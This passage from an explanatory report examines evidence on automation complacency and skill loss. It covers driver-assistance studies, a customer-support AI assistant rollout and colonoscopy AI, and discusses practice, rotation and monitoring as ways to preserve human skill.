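In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled between the first fortnight and the second. This is weak evidence of growing complacency because it was measured over very little driving. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes with Pilot Assist on, shared among ten people, so a few long meals or grooming sessions could have produced it. The increase for group A could also be due to chance.

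An earlier IIHS release, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, reported that drivers were more than twice as likely to be disengaged after a month. Those drivers were the same ten people as in group A, so the release isn't separate evidence.

Group C used Pilot Assist much more and was distracted about a third of the time from the start. Its drivers had the newest software, which used colour and sound to make its reminders to hold the wheel more and more urgent. But Reagan and colleagues had also recruited people who drove more on highways, and had given them training that emphasised the system's benefits. They therefore can't tell whether the new reminders helped.

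Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. Someone may turn it on to eat a sandwich that they might otherwise have eaten while driving manually. Some of the difference between assisted and manual driving may therefore come from drivers saving their distractions for when the system is on.

Neither study tested whether people got worse at steering or braking by themselves. The Tesla results are good evidence that drivers learned to satisfy a monitor, and the Volvo results are weaker evidence of reduced attention.

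### What support agents learned from AI

In customer service, many people seem to have learned from long use of AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant. It suggested replies, which agents could use, change or ignore.

The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with colleagues who did not yet have it. A busy season or a faulty product should affect both groups, so it is less likely to distort the comparison. This design is still weaker than random assignment if the agents who got the assistant first were, for other reasons, improving at a different rate from the rest.

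On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and better. The most experienced and skilled agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work declined slightly. Business Data Solutions' *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the research, puts the productivity gain at about 30% for low-skilled agents and close to zero for high-skilled ones.

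Customer service agents can become more productive with an AI assistant without learning anything, because a beginner who copies every suggestion will do better work until the software stops. Outages help to separate copying from learning, since agents then have to write replies themselves. If they had only been copying, their performance should fall back to its level before they got the tool. According to Business Data Solutions, agents showed evidence of learning even during outages.

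Outages are useful for this purpose because the company doesn't choose when they happen and agents can't prepare for them. But they are usually short, and good performance for an hour doesn't show that agents would still do well after a month without suggestions. An average across all agents could also hide a loss among the best.

The small decline in quality among the most skilled agents occurred while they had the assistant, so it is not evidence of lost skill. They may have accepted suggestions slightly worse than what they would have written, which would be overreliance. Comparing their work during outages with their work before the rollout would better test whether their own ability had declined.

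These findings count against the claim that using AI generally erodes skill. Bainbridge's operators lost practice because a machine did the work for them, but the support agents still had to read each customer's message and decide what to send. New agents also saw many example answers that they could reuse later. A box around a polyp shows the doctor where to look but may teach little about how to search the next patient's bowel, which might be why the less experienced Norwegian doctors kept no measurable benefit.

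An assistant's effect on skill probably also depends on how much its user has left to learn. Beginners can gain from good examples, while experts have little to gain and may pay less attention. The support study doesn't show whether a later, more capable assistant would have the same effect, because its assistant used a version of GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT. If newer software handles the whole conversation and an employee only approves the result, the job becomes much more like the one Bainbridge described.

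### Ways to preserve skill and attention

The most direct response to lost practice is to schedule time for practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. The Decoder reports that after the Polish study, experts called for regular practice without AI, along with training and monitoring of doctors' performance.

The Polish centres effectively had such a schedule already, because the AI was off on some days. If AI caused the decline there, doing almost half of all colonoscopies without AI did not prevent it. The Japanese centre had a similar mix and no decline. Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who always used AI, so neither can show whether unaided work protects skill. A trial could randomly assign doctors to use AI every day or on four days out of five, then compare how well the two groups perform without it.

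Unaided sessions also let a hospital notice if its doctors are getting worse. But in the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 31.9% before they had it, so some of their patients would lose a benefit on days without it.

Training on failures lets an instructor present in an afternoon what a user might not meet in years. Bainbridge recommended simulators for this, but warned that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so operators also need to practise general strategies for solving problems. Other studies suggest that a single course is not enough. Drivers tend to forget cruise control limitations they have learned about but not encountered, and doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed errors planted in a language model's output. Neither finding shows how well repeated practice on realistic failures would work.

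Rotation means moving people between watching an automatic system and doing the work themselves. Given the half-hour limit on watching for rare events, they should probably switch often. But a person who takes over needs time to catch up, and if that takes 15 minutes, half of a half-hour turn passes before they are fully useful. Rotation would therefore suit work made up of separate cases, such as reading X-rays, better than a continuous process. Someone driving alone can't rotate, and the studies of endoscopists, drivers and support agents did not test rotation.

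Drivers more urgently need a monitor that is harder to satisfy without paying attention. Mueller and colleagues tested reminders over time and found that they changed behaviour quickly, but the car rewarded the wrong behaviour. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes checks something closer to attention, though drivers may learn its timing too. A manufacturer could test this by repeating the month-long study with such a camera and coding video from the whole drive.

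Another option is to give AI mainly to the people it helps most. Pedersen and colleagues recommend prioritising trainees and early-career doctors, and the results for support agents suggest a similar approach. But trainees have not yet built the skills that experienced doctors rely on when the software fails. A hospital that follows this recommendation could have each trainee do some sessions without AI and check whether detection in those sessions keeps improving.
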